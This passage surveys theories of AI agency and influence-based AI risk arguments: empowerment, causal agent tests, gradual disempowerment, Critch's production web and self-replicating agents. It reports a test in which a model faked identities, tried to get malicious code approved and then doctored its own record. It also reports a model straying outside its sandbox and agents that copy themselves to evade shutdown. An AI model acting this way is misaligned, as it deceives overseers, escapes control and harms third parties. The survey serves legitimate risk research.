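A positive α should make the system more persistent, and a negative α less. An operator would set the level of persistence with a slider, and software would adjust α until the first probe's estimate matched that level.

If this worked, regulators could require developers to test their systems before release, set different limits for different industries, and prohibit any system above a certain level of agency. Insurers could charge more for systems with higher levels. For critical infrastructure, Boddy and Joseph suggest low preference rigidity and little independence, but high goal persistence so that the system does its job reliably.

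That combination resembles the agent in Christiano's reply to Soares, which gets past every obstacle on the way to X but stops pursuing X when someone changes the prompt. Measuring rigidity separately from persistence could therefore help show which kind of wanting a system has. The fit isn't perfect, because a system might keep few preferences across tasks and still refuse to abandon its current task.

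Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that the proposal still needs empirical validation. A probe learns from examples that researchers choose, so it might miss forms of persistence that the examples don't include. If Soares is right about long tasks, a strict limit on persistence would also make systems less useful, which would give companies a reason to oppose the limit. Since rigidity concerns preferences and persistence concerns goals, a reader who wants to define agency without either could accept only the measure of independent operation.

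### The enactive account

The "minimal agency" that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009 belongs to enactivism, which ties agency to how living things maintain themselves. Fourie sets out the three conditions for minimal agency.

- **Individuality:** a system must distinguish itself from its surroundings, without relying on an observer to draw the boundary. A bacterium does this by building and repairing its own membrane.
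- **Normativity:** the system's own conditions of existence must determine what counts as going well or badly for it. Sugar is good for a bacterium that would starve without it.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system must actively regulate its exchange with its environment. A bacterium that swims towards sugar does this, whereas one that merely drifts with the current does not.

In 2025, Barandiaran and Almendros applied these conditions to language models and concluded that the models are not agents. A model is not the product of its own activity, because engineers build it and other people keep its computers running. It doesn't generate its own norms or goals either, and it only partly meets the third condition.

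Dung's approach is deliberately more permissive. He argues that a definition ruling out artificial agency from the start can't describe the differences between AI systems. The enactive definition puts a language model that answers one question, a coding agent that works for days, and a stone in the same class. It also counts a harmless bacterium as an agent, so it doesn't separate dangerous systems from harmless ones.

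The enactive verdict is only partly reassuring, because it removes one reason to expect AI systems to protect themselves but leaves another. An organism that must keep repairing itself has a built-in need to survive, and a language model has no such need. But Russell's coffee robot has a reason to avoid being switched off even without a metabolism, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. This is true whether the robot or its owner chose the goal.

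Evidence from tests supports the same conclusion. Fourie describes an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's unreleased model Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of a piece of software, created several fake identities, and tried to trick one maintainer into approving malicious code. When someone challenged it, the model altered its earlier activity to make that activity look harmless. Barandiaran and Almendros could argue that no agent did any of this, but the maintainer would have needed the same protection either way.

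The verdict might change if an AI system began to copy itself and pay for its own computers, because it would then help maintain the conditions for its own existence. By that point it would be much harder to switch off, so waiting for AI systems to meet the enactive conditions would be a poor way to decide when to take precautions.

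## Agency as influence over the future

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale relies on someone judging how great a system's impact is. Information theory, the mathematics of signals and uncertainty, offers a way to calculate influence instead. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv treat an agent's actions as a message sent through the world to its own sensors. The more of the message can get through, the more control the agent has.

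### Empowerment

The calculation uses mutual information, which is the average number of bits learned about one thing by observing another. Suppose an agent takes a sequence of actions, and an observer who sees only the resulting state tries to infer the sequence. If every sequence leads to the same state, the observer learns nothing and the mutual information is zero. If the agent chooses with equal probability between two sequences that lead to different states, the observer learns 1 bit.

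Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action. Klyubin and colleagues therefore define empowerment as the largest value that any way of choosing the actions could produce:

empowerment = max *I*(sequence of actions; resulting state).

If chance doesn't affect the outcomes of its actions, an agent maximises this quantity by making every state it can reach equally likely. Its empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of those states.

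Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey also called *Empowerment*, illustrate this with an agent on a grid. At each step, it can move one cell north, south, east or west, or stay put. That gives 5 × 5 = 25 two-step sequences, but many end in the same place. On open ground, the agent can reach 13 cells: its own, the 4 next to it and the 8 two steps away. Its empowerment is log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. In a corner it can reach only 6 cells, which lowers its empowerment to log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits.

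The calculation does not include any cell the agent is trying to reach, so empowerment has the third grade of goal-freedom. Like Tarsney's definition of power, empowerment concerns what an agent could bring about, but it reduces this to a single number.

An agent's empowerment depends on how far ahead the observer looks. Over one step, an agent in a small locked room can have the same empowerment as an agent in an open field. Over a hundred steps, an agent in a connected maze of 100 cells can reach any cell, so its empowerment is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits wherever it starts.

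Empowerment also depends on the agent's sensors. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes it as the options "available and visible" to an organism. An agent that can push a box but cannot detect it has the same empowerment as if the box did not exist. This would be a serious omission in a measure of danger, because a factory's software can poison a river even if it has no sensor in the water. A safety researcher would need to measure the states that matter to people, whether or not the machine can detect them.

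Bits of influence, like bits of optimization, don't measure importance. A panel of ten switches for coloured lights can produce 2^10 = 1,024 patterns, which makes 10 bits, while a switch that opens a dam provides only 1. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) similarly proves that an AI assistant that tries to maximise a person's empowerment may prefer to give them control over many things irrelevant to any goal they might have, even if another option would let them achieve every such goal.

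### Estimating the influence of language models

Counting reachable states is hard when an agent works with text, because many sentences can describe the same state. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, trained a neural network to estimate how much an agent's actions reveal about the states that follow. Their measure, effective empowerment, uses the actions the agent actually tends to take. An agent on open ground that always walks north has an empowerment of 3.70 bits over two steps, but an effective empowerment of zero.

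In one test, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page of a shopping website and log in as an administrator. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, did this in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step. The estimated mutual information averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. Mutual information is never negative, but the estimate can be because it is approximate. The calculation included no information about the value of logging in, so a similar estimate might help people notice when a system gains access to something, even if nobody has listed that kind of access in advance.

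The estimate can also be high when a model is confused rather than in control. In a customer-service test where every model failed at least 93 percent of the tasks, the smaller models scored higher than the larger model because they invented invalid commands and received many different error messages. Song and colleagues add that their measure doesn't capture influence on the beliefs and decisions of others, so it could miss a system whose power came from persuading people.

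### What happens when actions work differently

Empowerment takes the effects of an agent's actions as fixed. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

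Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it sometimes slips the other way. There is cheese in one of the outer squares. The causal diagram is

choice → position → cheese eaten.

At first, the mouse ends up on the side it chose 75 percent of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of eating cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. An experimenter can change either arrow after the choice and give the mouse enough trials to learn about the change.

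| Setting | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | Chance of cheese if it chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Cheese usually on the left (90 percent) | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Mouse usually slips (75 percent) | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse passes the test if it switches from right to left after either change, and fails if it keeps going right, even though going right was ideal in the original setting.

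To find out what the mouse values, the experimenter tests what it is adapting for. They arrange for the mouse to get cheese equally often wherever it stands, which cuts the arrow from position to cheese. The mouse now stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. Nothing in the diagram comes after the cheese, so there is no further arrow to cut, and Kenton and colleagues label the cheese as the utility variable. They also check whether the mouse ignores where the cheese is when its choice no longer affects its position. If it does, its earlier responses were for the sake of the effects of its choice, which makes the choice a decision.

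The definition therefore doesn't specify a target, but the full procedure finds decisions and utility variables together. The proof that it works also assumes agents maximise expected utility. Because the experimenter needn't know the goal in advance, the procedure reaches the second grade of goal-freedom. A sceptic such as Rehak could accept the first part, in which someone changes how a system's actions work and records whether its behaviour changes, without agreeing that the system values anything.

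Kenton and colleagues think this improves on the method of Orseau and colleagues, which considers only what a system does and so might count the rock in the pipe as an agent. But the new test requires an experimenter to decide what counts as the system. A thermostat connected to an air conditioner will not adapt to the change, so it fails the test by itself. The thermostat and its design process together pass, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Similarly, a policy learned by reinforcement learning usually fails after training, but the training process that produced it passes.

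The test can reveal influence that a developer has overlooked. A system that recommends articles might push users towards extreme views because their clicks then become easier to predict. An earlier proposal tried to remove this incentive by basing the system's reward on clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than on actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such a model from past clicks. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the model would change, and so would the system's policy. By the causal test, the system would still be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

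### Choosing a frame

The result of the mouse experiment depends on which variables the diagram includes. If the experimenter leaves out the cheese, the procedure labels the mouse's position as the utility variable, so the mouse seems to care about where it stands. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every judgement about agency depends on a choice like this, which they call a reference frame. They make this case for each of four properties of agency, adapted from Barandiaran and colleagues.

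Individuality requires a boundary between the agent and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or as part of the world. It is similarly unclear whether a language model's scaffold is part of the agent or part of its surroundings.

An agent must also be the source of its actions. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, we would normally trace the movement to the ball and its operator. But a formal analysis can identify different sources depending on which causal variables it includes.

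Normativity here means having goals or norms. As Ngo also pointed out, almost any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees can seem to have the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees, and a rock can seem to have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. An observer needs a principle for dismissing such goals, such as Dennett's requirement that a goal help predict behaviour.

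The last property, adaptivity, depends on which changes in behaviour count. A program that follows a fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs. It is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues argue philosophically and leave a formal proof to later work. They define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, so their definition isn't goal-free. Their conclusion still matters here because measures of influence also need a frame, including a boundary, a time period and a list of relevant outcomes.

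The measures can still be useful. Speed also depends on a frame, but speed limits work because everyone measures speed relative to the road. A regulator could likewise specify the frame for measuring an AI system's influence. A developer who was free to choose the frame could draw the boundary around the model and leave out the tools that give it most of its influence.

### Plasticity, the counterpart of empowerment

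Much the same group of researchers also studied how the environment influences the agent. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) define plasticity as how much an agent's observations influence its actions, again measured in bits. They prove that an agent's plasticity equals the empowerment of its environment. If two poker players treat each other as the environment, one player's influence over the other equals the other's plasticity.

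An AI system's plasticity to people's signals similarly limits their control over it. Suppose an operator tosses a coin to decide whether to tell a system to stop or carry on. A system that always obeys has 1 bit of plasticity to the instruction, and one that always ignores it has none. If the operator always gave the same instruction, the measured plasticity would be zero even for a perfectly obedient system, because there would be no variation for it to respond to.

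There can be a tradeoff between plasticity and empowerment. Abel and colleagues imagine a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse can learn from the light but not control it. In the room at the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing new from the light. In general, plasticity and empowerment over the same period cannot add up to more than the information that the agent's actions and observations can carry. If actions and observations are both yes-or-no signals, the limit is about one bit per exchange.

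A powerful system can still be easy to correct. A system that exchanges millions of bits with the world can easily reserve one for a stop instruction. It could also have great influence during one period and respond to its operators during another.

Abel and colleagues suggest that a system is an agent if and only if it has some empowerment and some plasticity. This definition doesn't mention goals, and it excludes Dung's random robot because nothing the robot observes affects what it does. But if a machine ignores everything it observes, people can't correct it by giving it instructions. If it were powerful enough, it would be dangerous even though it wouldn't be an agent under this definition.

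### A risk argument from influence

These ideas support an argument for AI risk that makes no claim about what machines want.

1. Some AI systems will have great influence over things people depend on, such as electricity, money and food.
2. Any such system will sometimes do harm, for example because of a mistake, a bad instruction or an unexpected situation.
3. People normally limit harm of this kind by noticing it and correcting the system.
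4. Some of these influential systems will not respond to correction, or will respond too late.
5. The harm they do can therefore continue or spread, whatever they are aiming at and even if they are aiming at nothing.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give two related reasons for measuring power. People need to recognise an AI system that is amassing power, and they need to know how much power they retain as they hand over control in many small steps.

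The fourth premise requires more than a lack of plasticity. A system that speeds up when told to stop, and stops when told to carry on, has the same 1 bit of plasticity as an obedient one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a similar point about controls whose labels no longer match their effects. Swapping the labels doesn't change the amount of information, but people who rely on the labels may never get what they want.

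Empowerment can be compared with a measure by Heitzig and Potham, which takes a range of goals a person might have and estimates how likely the person would be to achieve each one if they tried. Whether people can correct an AI system is likewise a matter of whether they would succeed if they tried. The argument therefore needs human goals, but a sceptic about machine minds has no reason to object to those.

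The argument also applies to dams and chemical plants, where few people would dispute it. This makes it easy to accept, but also means it reveals little about what might be distinctive about AI.

### Having influence and using it

The main objection is that a system can have influence without tending to use or expand it. Salge and colleagues introduce empowerment by observing that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no wine to open. Owning one gives a person another option, but it doesn't mean they will use it or seek more options. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) similarly describes empowerment as a measure of possibility. Carlsmith predicts that some systems will actively seek power, but a high empowerment score is no reason to expect this.

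A system built to increase its own empowerment is an exception. Salge and colleagues explain that such a system would avoid getting stuck and would have a drive to avoid its own death, because a dead agent has zero empowerment. It would seek power without needing it for anything else. But keeping its options open would be its goal, so the explanation would still rely on a goal. Such a system would also be a poor tool for any task that left it with fewer options.

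A more general reply is that influence can cause accidents even if a system doesn't tend to seek more of it. In one test by Song and colleagues, the language model Qwen2.5 was supposed to use a copy of Reddit on a closed test server. In 40 percent of its runs, it went to outside websites, including the real Reddit. It performed poorly on its tasks, but its measured influence remained quite high. It may simply have entered a familiar address. If it had been able to spend money or delete accounts on those sites, it could have done damage without having escape as a goal.

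Small risks also add up. Suppose a system makes 1,000 important decisions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a serious error. Over ten years it will make 3.65 million decisions, so we should expect three or four serious errors. How much they matter depends largely on whether people can undo them.

This reply answers half of the objection by explaining how influence can do harm even if a system has no tendency to use it for anything in particular, but it doesn't explain why a system would expand its influence. The login experiment shows that researchers can sometimes detect an expansion as it happens, not that they can predict one. A system that makes errors by accident also doesn't hide them from engineers or look for another opportunity when someone fixes them. Accidents could permanently disempower humanity only if one were enormous or many reinforced each other.

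### The five systems by influence and correction

A thermostat chooses between on and off, so each decision provides at most 1 bit of influence, and its decisions affect only one room. It meets the definition of an agent suggested by Abel and colleagues because it responds to the temperature and to the dial, but it is harmless because its influence is small and it is easy to correct.

AlphaZero can open a game of chess with any of 20 legal moves, which gives it log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits of influence on its first turn. All of this influence is over the board, and people can end the game whenever they like. Its training process would pass the causal test, but a trained policy would generally fail it if someone changed what its moves did.

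A language model that answers one question has a huge number of possible replies, so its empowerment is large if the observer counts different texts but small if they count only its direct effects on the world. It stops before it can discover a change in how its actions work. People can correct it by ignoring the answer, unless the answer has persuaded them not to.

The coding agent is likely to pass the causal test, because it can detect that a command no longer works and try another. Its influence depends on its access. It might be harmless if it can only read files, but hazardous if it has an administrator's password for a power grid. People's ability to correct it depends on whether a stop instruction works while it is running.

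The supply chain has the most influence of the five. It also passes the causal test if the observer draws the boundary around all the firms and their software, because it finds new routes when the old ones stop working. It is hard to correct because no single program can receive an instruction on behalf of the whole chain.

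## Risk arguments that use no notion of agency

Measuring a system's influence shows how much damage it could do, but not why its influence would grow. Several writers look for the explanation in what people do with new technology or in how companies compete. If they are right, one can argue for AI risk without deciding whether any machine is an agent.

### Flint's minimalist argument

In *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*, Flint (2021) looked for the least that someone has to believe in order to worry about AI. The argument assumes nothing about agency or goals, and it doesn't assume that AI will develop quickly or that a single system will end up in charge.

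1. Every powerful system in the world today needs people as parts.
2. People may soon build powerful systems that don't.
3. They will be able to improve such systems at every level.
4. Human power will therefore grow quickly, over years or decades.
5. Rapid growth in human power has raised existential risk in the past, so by default we should expect it to do so again.

A system is powerful in this sense if a small change to its design would have a much larger effect on the future of life on Earth. The justice system qualifies, but it could not deliver a summons without its staff. Google's search engine answers each query without human help, but it would soon fail without the people who maintain its software, data centres and power supply. The Curiosity rover can do a few things on Mars by itself, but affects the future only through the people who study its data.

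The third step depends on what people can tinker with. Engineers have improved aeroplanes and saucepans by trial and error, but nobody can do the same to a judge's mind. If a court were made entirely of software, engineers could tinker with every part of it. Since people tend to use whatever gives them power, Flint expects them to deploy such systems and keep improving them. There would be a period when they gained power quickly, whether they then kept it forever, for decades, or for a few minutes before losing it to a machine.

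Most of the doubt concerns the last step. To avoid arguing in a circle, Flint sets aside the risk from AI and points out that the other existential risks were absent or much smaller a few thousand years ago. That is only one historical trend, and most of the rise came very late, with nuclear weapons. Ploughs and steam engines also made people more powerful without threatening extinction, although later inventions built on them. The danger may therefore depend more on which powers people gain than on how fast they gain them. Some new powers, such as the ability to track asteroids, make people safer. Flint accepts exceptions and claims only that risk rises by default. But even a reliable default would not tell us how large the rise will be, since an increase from one in a million to two in a million would fit the trend.

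Flint also compares humanity to a teenager who suddenly receives vast wealth and the ability to remake the physical world. This would probably go badly, though it might go well if the power arrived slowly, as the teenager grew wiser. The comparison gives a reason why speed should matter, which the historical trend does not. In 2021, Flint saw no sign that anyone was choosing a safe speed, because companies seemed to be introducing machine learning at the pace set by economic incentives. Similarly, if countries had built nuclear weapons at the rate the market would support, few people would think that anyone had chosen that rate because it was wise.

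Flint's argument mentions only human goals, so Rehak could accept every step. It ends with humanity gaining power, whereas Carlsmith's ends with nearly all of humanity losing it. A war fought with weapons that AI helped to design would confirm Flint's fears even if every machine obeyed its orders. Someone persuaded by this argument alone might reasonably work on arms control and ignore whether machines will resist shutdown. Flint still considers goal-directedness central to solving the alignment problem, but not to showing that the problem exists.

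### Critch's agent-agnostic processes

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes one way people might lose their power without any particular machine taking it. He focuses on social and economic processes that continue regardless of which people, firms or machines fill the roles in them.

A group of friends walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people lead the way at different times. Someone who wanted to keep one friend away from the restaurant might find it easier to change the whole group's mind than that friend's.

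Critch's main example is a story about a "production web". Technology companies begin selling software that helps managers run a business. It soon does nearly all of a manager's job, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade more and more with each other, until together they can make everything they need. They replace their remaining workers with software and robots, and give the workers generous severance pay. Goods become so cheap that nobody can show in court that the companies are harming consumers, and even the boards can't tell whether their companies still serve people. By the time everyone agrees something has gone wrong, the companies are too well defended for anyone to stop them, and people depend on them for their basic needs. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

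Critch then changes the details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with their customers, while countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones. The ending stays the same because companies that automate keep outcompeting those that don't. Critch calls this competitive pressure a control loop. Anyone who notices the loop can predict that people will lose their roles, even if they can't tell whose job will go first.

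War can work in the same way. Suppose two countries deter each other by threatening total retaliation, and one country's detection system falsely reports an attack. The result may be the same whether a computer launches the missiles or an officer launches them under standing orders. Better detection systems would help, and so would ending the countries' reliance on these threats for their security.

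An agent-agnostic process resembles Flint's optimizing systems because it returns to its course after a disturbance, but Critch avoids calling it an agent because he thinks the term would cause more confusion than it is worth. He regards "many companies each did their part" and "competition pushed people out" as compatible explanations of the same events, much as chemistry and biology both describe the human body. The first explanation suggests giving every AI system a strong preference against human extinction, while the second suggests reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level.

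### Whether the companies would still serve their owners

In the discussion of Critch's post, Paul Christiano considers a company whose AI systems do what its owners want. The company can automate everything, trade with the production web and produce as efficiently as its competitors, then spend what it earns on its owners. If oxygen ran short, the owners would want oxygen, and their systems would work as hard to get it as they had to build factories. Christiano concludes that if the companies end up benefiting nobody, their AI systems must have been misaligned in the ordinary sense.

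Critch replies that alignment comes in degrees, and that competition can reduce it. At first an automated chief executive checks its plans with the board. The checks slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to consult it less often, even after the executive warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer all companies to slow down, but no board wants to slow down alone. Small losses of alignment can add up over many decisions. If each decision preserves 99.99 percent of what the owners care about, and the losses compound, only about 37 percent is left after 10,000 decisions.

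Christiano doesn't accept this as a case of aligned AI gone wrong. A system that keeps its owners content from day to day while drifting away from what they really want is, for him, a central example of misalignment. He also thinks that looking after people costs too little to put a company at a serious disadvantage. Suppose that everyone else reinvests 99 percent of their income, while one group reinvests 95 percent and spends the rest on living well. If wealth grows in proportion to reinvestment, then by the time the others are 10,000 times richer, the group is

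10,000^(95/99) ≈ 6,900

times richer. It has kept about 69 percent of its original share of the world's wealth. Christiano's own rough estimate for this example was about half. Either way, the group can live very well for a long time before competition ruins it.

Critch answered that people who want to keep their influence will often invest in, or copy, the businesses that care least about human values, because those businesses grow fastest. Christiano asked why they would grow faster, and the two did not settle this. Another commenter argued that a few governments control most of the world's economy and would surely step in if truthful AI advisers warned them of extinction. Critch was less confident, and gave at least a 10 percent chance that rival cultures would keep loosening their control over AI until humanity died out. He gave at most about a 3 percent chance that a single AI system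 would take over the world.

The exchange brings goals back into the argument, because it matters whether a company's software pursues what its owners want. But no system in the story has to seek power. The story depends on both imperfectly aligned systems and people failing to agree on a slower pace, and one commentator thought it would lose most of its plausibility if either problem went away. Later reviewers of the post disagreed about how much this matters. One considered the post among the most important pieces on AI risk because it showed that the problem "is not about agency", while another called it a distraction from the biggest problems, which that reviewer thought were about agency.

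### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues extended this kind of argument from companies to society, under the name gradual disempowerment. They argue that people could permanently lose control even if AI improves without a sudden jump in ability. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Jedlička summarises how they expect this to happen in the economy, culture and politics.

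In the economy, AI replaces workers and then decision-makers, so production depends less and less on people. In culture, AI systems produce more of what people read and watch, and may exploit their weaknesses. In politics, an efficient bureaucracy run by AI leaves citizens with little say. Changes in one area can speed up changes in another. A government that no longer needs its citizens' labour has less reason to look after them, and citizens who have lost their incomes find it harder to put pressure on the government. The need for human labour also used to limit harmful ideas, because a society whose ideas made people unable to work would not last long. Once machines do the work, such ideas can spread without stopping production.

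Gradual loss of control doesn't require an AI system with a plan. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies it as unintentional and caused by many agents. The paper's example is an economy in which AI displaces so many workers that people can't afford what they need to survive. Much of the remedy the paper proposes lies outside the AI systems, in managing how society adopts them and making sure that people's needs are met.

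*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic's notes on the work of Kulveit and colleagues, first considers who would get the money. People who lose their wages may still own companies, land and computers. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems earn wages, competition between them may push those wages down to the cost of running a computer, and a government could also tax the wages at more than 50 percent. Human owners would also remain the customers for culture, so films and ideologies that harmed their audience would tend to lose out to ones that helped people do well.

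On these assumptions, most people could still lose their power, but to other people. The critic finds this concentration of power more likely than everyone losing power. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If they have truthful AI advisers, they will learn that they are about to lose control, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. The critic guesses that, if researchers solve technical alignment, universal disempowerment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

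This limits the argument less than it might seem to, because Carlsmith's fifth premise concerns the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity, and a world that a few dozen people controlled forever would fit that description. But it would be a different catastrophe from the one Carlsmith had in mind, because humans would be responsible for it.

Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument also question what "aligned" means here. Companies and governments deploy most AI systems, and these institutions serve people less faithfully than they appear to. A system that served a government department perfectly might help the department outlast any human control over it. Truthful advice would not always be enough either. An AI adviser might tell a citizen that only a radical reform of the government would help, and then refuse to assist because the reform would break the law.

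The critic tries to improve the argument by making people willing participants. In this scenario, there are about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones that adapt their products. The AI systems don't seek power, but they flatter their users and sometimes pursue worthless projects of their own. People who use them anyway get ahead and adopt beliefs that justify doing so, such as the belief that a machine has as much right as anyone to spend resources on paperclips. Those who object deploy fewer AI systems and become a shrinking minority. The scenario requires the systems to stay at a middling level of alignment throughout. The critic doubts that they would, since companies would also put millions of capable AI systems to work on alignment research. That research would either improve alignment or fail for some more serious reason, such as deliberate sabotage.

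### Harms that accumulate

People can remain comfortable until quite late in a gradual disempowerment. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a more visibly damaging route, the accumulative hypothesis, in which many AI-related harms weaken society until it can no longer recover from a crisis. She contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system causes the catastrophe abruptly.

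A model shows how the order of events can matter. Suppose a society can absorb any shock smaller than 10 units. Each year AI causes a disruption that lowers this limit by 1, and repairs restore half of that year's loss. After fourteen years the limit is 3, and a shock of 4 units, which the society could have absorbed at the start, causes a collapse. Most of the explanation lies in the earlier disruptions, which an investigation of only the final shock would miss.

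Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made people distrust the news and each other. Citizens resist close government surveillance, and governments respond with more of it. Criminals have taken over huge numbers of household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and distrust makes it hard to organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into wider wars.

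Many of the people in this scenario have bad intentions, but the AI systems don't need any. The scenario also connects existential risk with the problems that AI ethicists study, such as manipulation and loss of privacy. Researchers often treat the two as separate. Kasirzadeh therefore wants a network of regulators to track how such harms combine, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. The proposal also includes central oversight of the most advanced AI.

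One objection to the accumulative hypothesis is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity survived. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. That example supports the claim that a crisis can spread around the world, but gives less support to the claim that the damage would be permanent, which an existential catastrophe requires. Societies that had lost their electricity and governments might still rebuild over several centuries. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh thinks admitting the complexity makes the account more realistic, and proposes computer simulations and a search for early warning signs. Until researchers have such tools, the hypothesis describes a possible route to catastrophe without showing how likely it is.

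### Selection without goals

None of these accounts gives machines a tendency to spread, but natural selection could. If systems vary and get copied, and some variants survive and spread better than others, those variants will become more common, even if, like a flu virus, they don't want to spread.

Even a small advantage can make a rare variation common. Suppose one program in a thousand has a variation that makes programs of its kind grow in number by 10 percent a week, while the number of other programs stays constant. After 73 weeks, the programs with the variation have multiplied by a factor of 1.1^73 ≈ 1,050 and make up slightly more than half of all programs.

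*Personality Self-Replicators* (2026) applies this reasoning to agents built with OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model act on a computer. These agents differ from one another in their text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, which describe each agent's personality and instructions. Copying a large language model is hard because its files are at least a million times bigger and some companies guard them. To replicate, an OpenClaw agent only has to copy its text files to a rented server and start the program there, and it can keep using a language model that somebody else runs.

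The post gives a harmless example in which a user tells an agent to copy itself, and it does so overnight with the user's account. The danger begins if copies run where no person is in charge of them. Agents will vary because each one changes whenever the model adds a line to its files. Some changes will help an agent earn money, avoid detection or make more copies. "Fitness" here means only success at spreading, and the post uses the term "quasi-goals" to set aside the question of whether a language model has real goals.

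Selection therefore offers the explanation that measures of influence lacked. It gives a reason to expect systems that keep themselves running and acquire resources, whatever anyone designed them to do. A sceptic who believes in evolution can accept this argument without attributing desires to software. The argument reaches the third grade of goal-freedom because it treats survival only as what the successful variants have in common, not as a target that any of them is steering towards.

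The agents in *Personality Self-Replicators* still have goals in some sense. The post describes them as problem solvers that want things in the behaviourist sense, and their ability to get around obstacles makes them harder to deal with than an ordinary computer virus. Selection explains why agents that spread would become common, but they would manage to spread largely through their skill at pursuing targets.

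The harm the post predicts is also modest, at least at first. Such agents might run cryptocurrency scams, send spam and use up computing power. Hosting companies could shut down their servers, language model providers could refuse them service, and banks could cut off their funds. These measures become less effective if an agent runs on a network that nobody controls and uses a model that anyone can download. Problems of this kind can be persistent. In 2021, police from eight countries seized the servers behind a computer virus called Emotet, and within a year it was spreading again. According to the post, an existential threat is nevertheless unlikely, partly because the agents can't become more capable than the language models they rely on.

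It also matters who does the selecting. Companies and customers decide which of most of today's AI systems get copied, and they choose ones that are useful and do as they are told, much as farmers have bred cattle for docility. Such selection could make AI systems safer, unless it rewards them for seeming helpful when they aren't. The argument is most worrying where people have stopped choosing, either because the copies have escaped their control or because competition leaves them little choice, as in the production web.

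### Agency as a relation between people and machines

Some sociologists would keep the word "agency" but stop looking for it inside the machine. In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) trace the assumption that agency is a property of an individual through decades of AI research, and reject it. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency emerges from social interactions and can't be separated from accountability. On this view, whether something counts as an agent can change with the observer and the legal setting, so engineers can't measure agency by looking inside a language model.

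This resembles Abel and colleagues' argument that agency depends on a frame of reference, but here the frame includes who is held responsible for the result. If a company's ordering software empties a warehouse by mistake, people may blame the software, the manager who installed it or the firm that sold it. Timaite and Castelle point out that companies and developers have an incentive to present their models as agents, because some of the blame can then fall on an opaque neural network. They think their account supports a system of "social licensing" for models that companies present as agents.

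The account is useful for assigning responsibility when many people and machines contribute to an outcome, as they would in the automated supply chain. It doesn't explain why such an outcome would be catastrophic, and it could make some dangers harder to describe. An engineer who wants to know whether a program will find a way around a blocked command needs to study what the program does, regardless of who is accountable for it.

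### How society might respond

The arguments about competition, gradual disempowerment and accumulating harm all depend on how people react. Jedlička criticises Kulveit et al. and Kasirzadeh for treating society as almost passive. In their scenarios, harmful changes reinforce one another and nothing counteracts them. In Jedlička's view, this makes the scenarios technologically deterministic, meaning they treat technology as following its own course and carrying society along.

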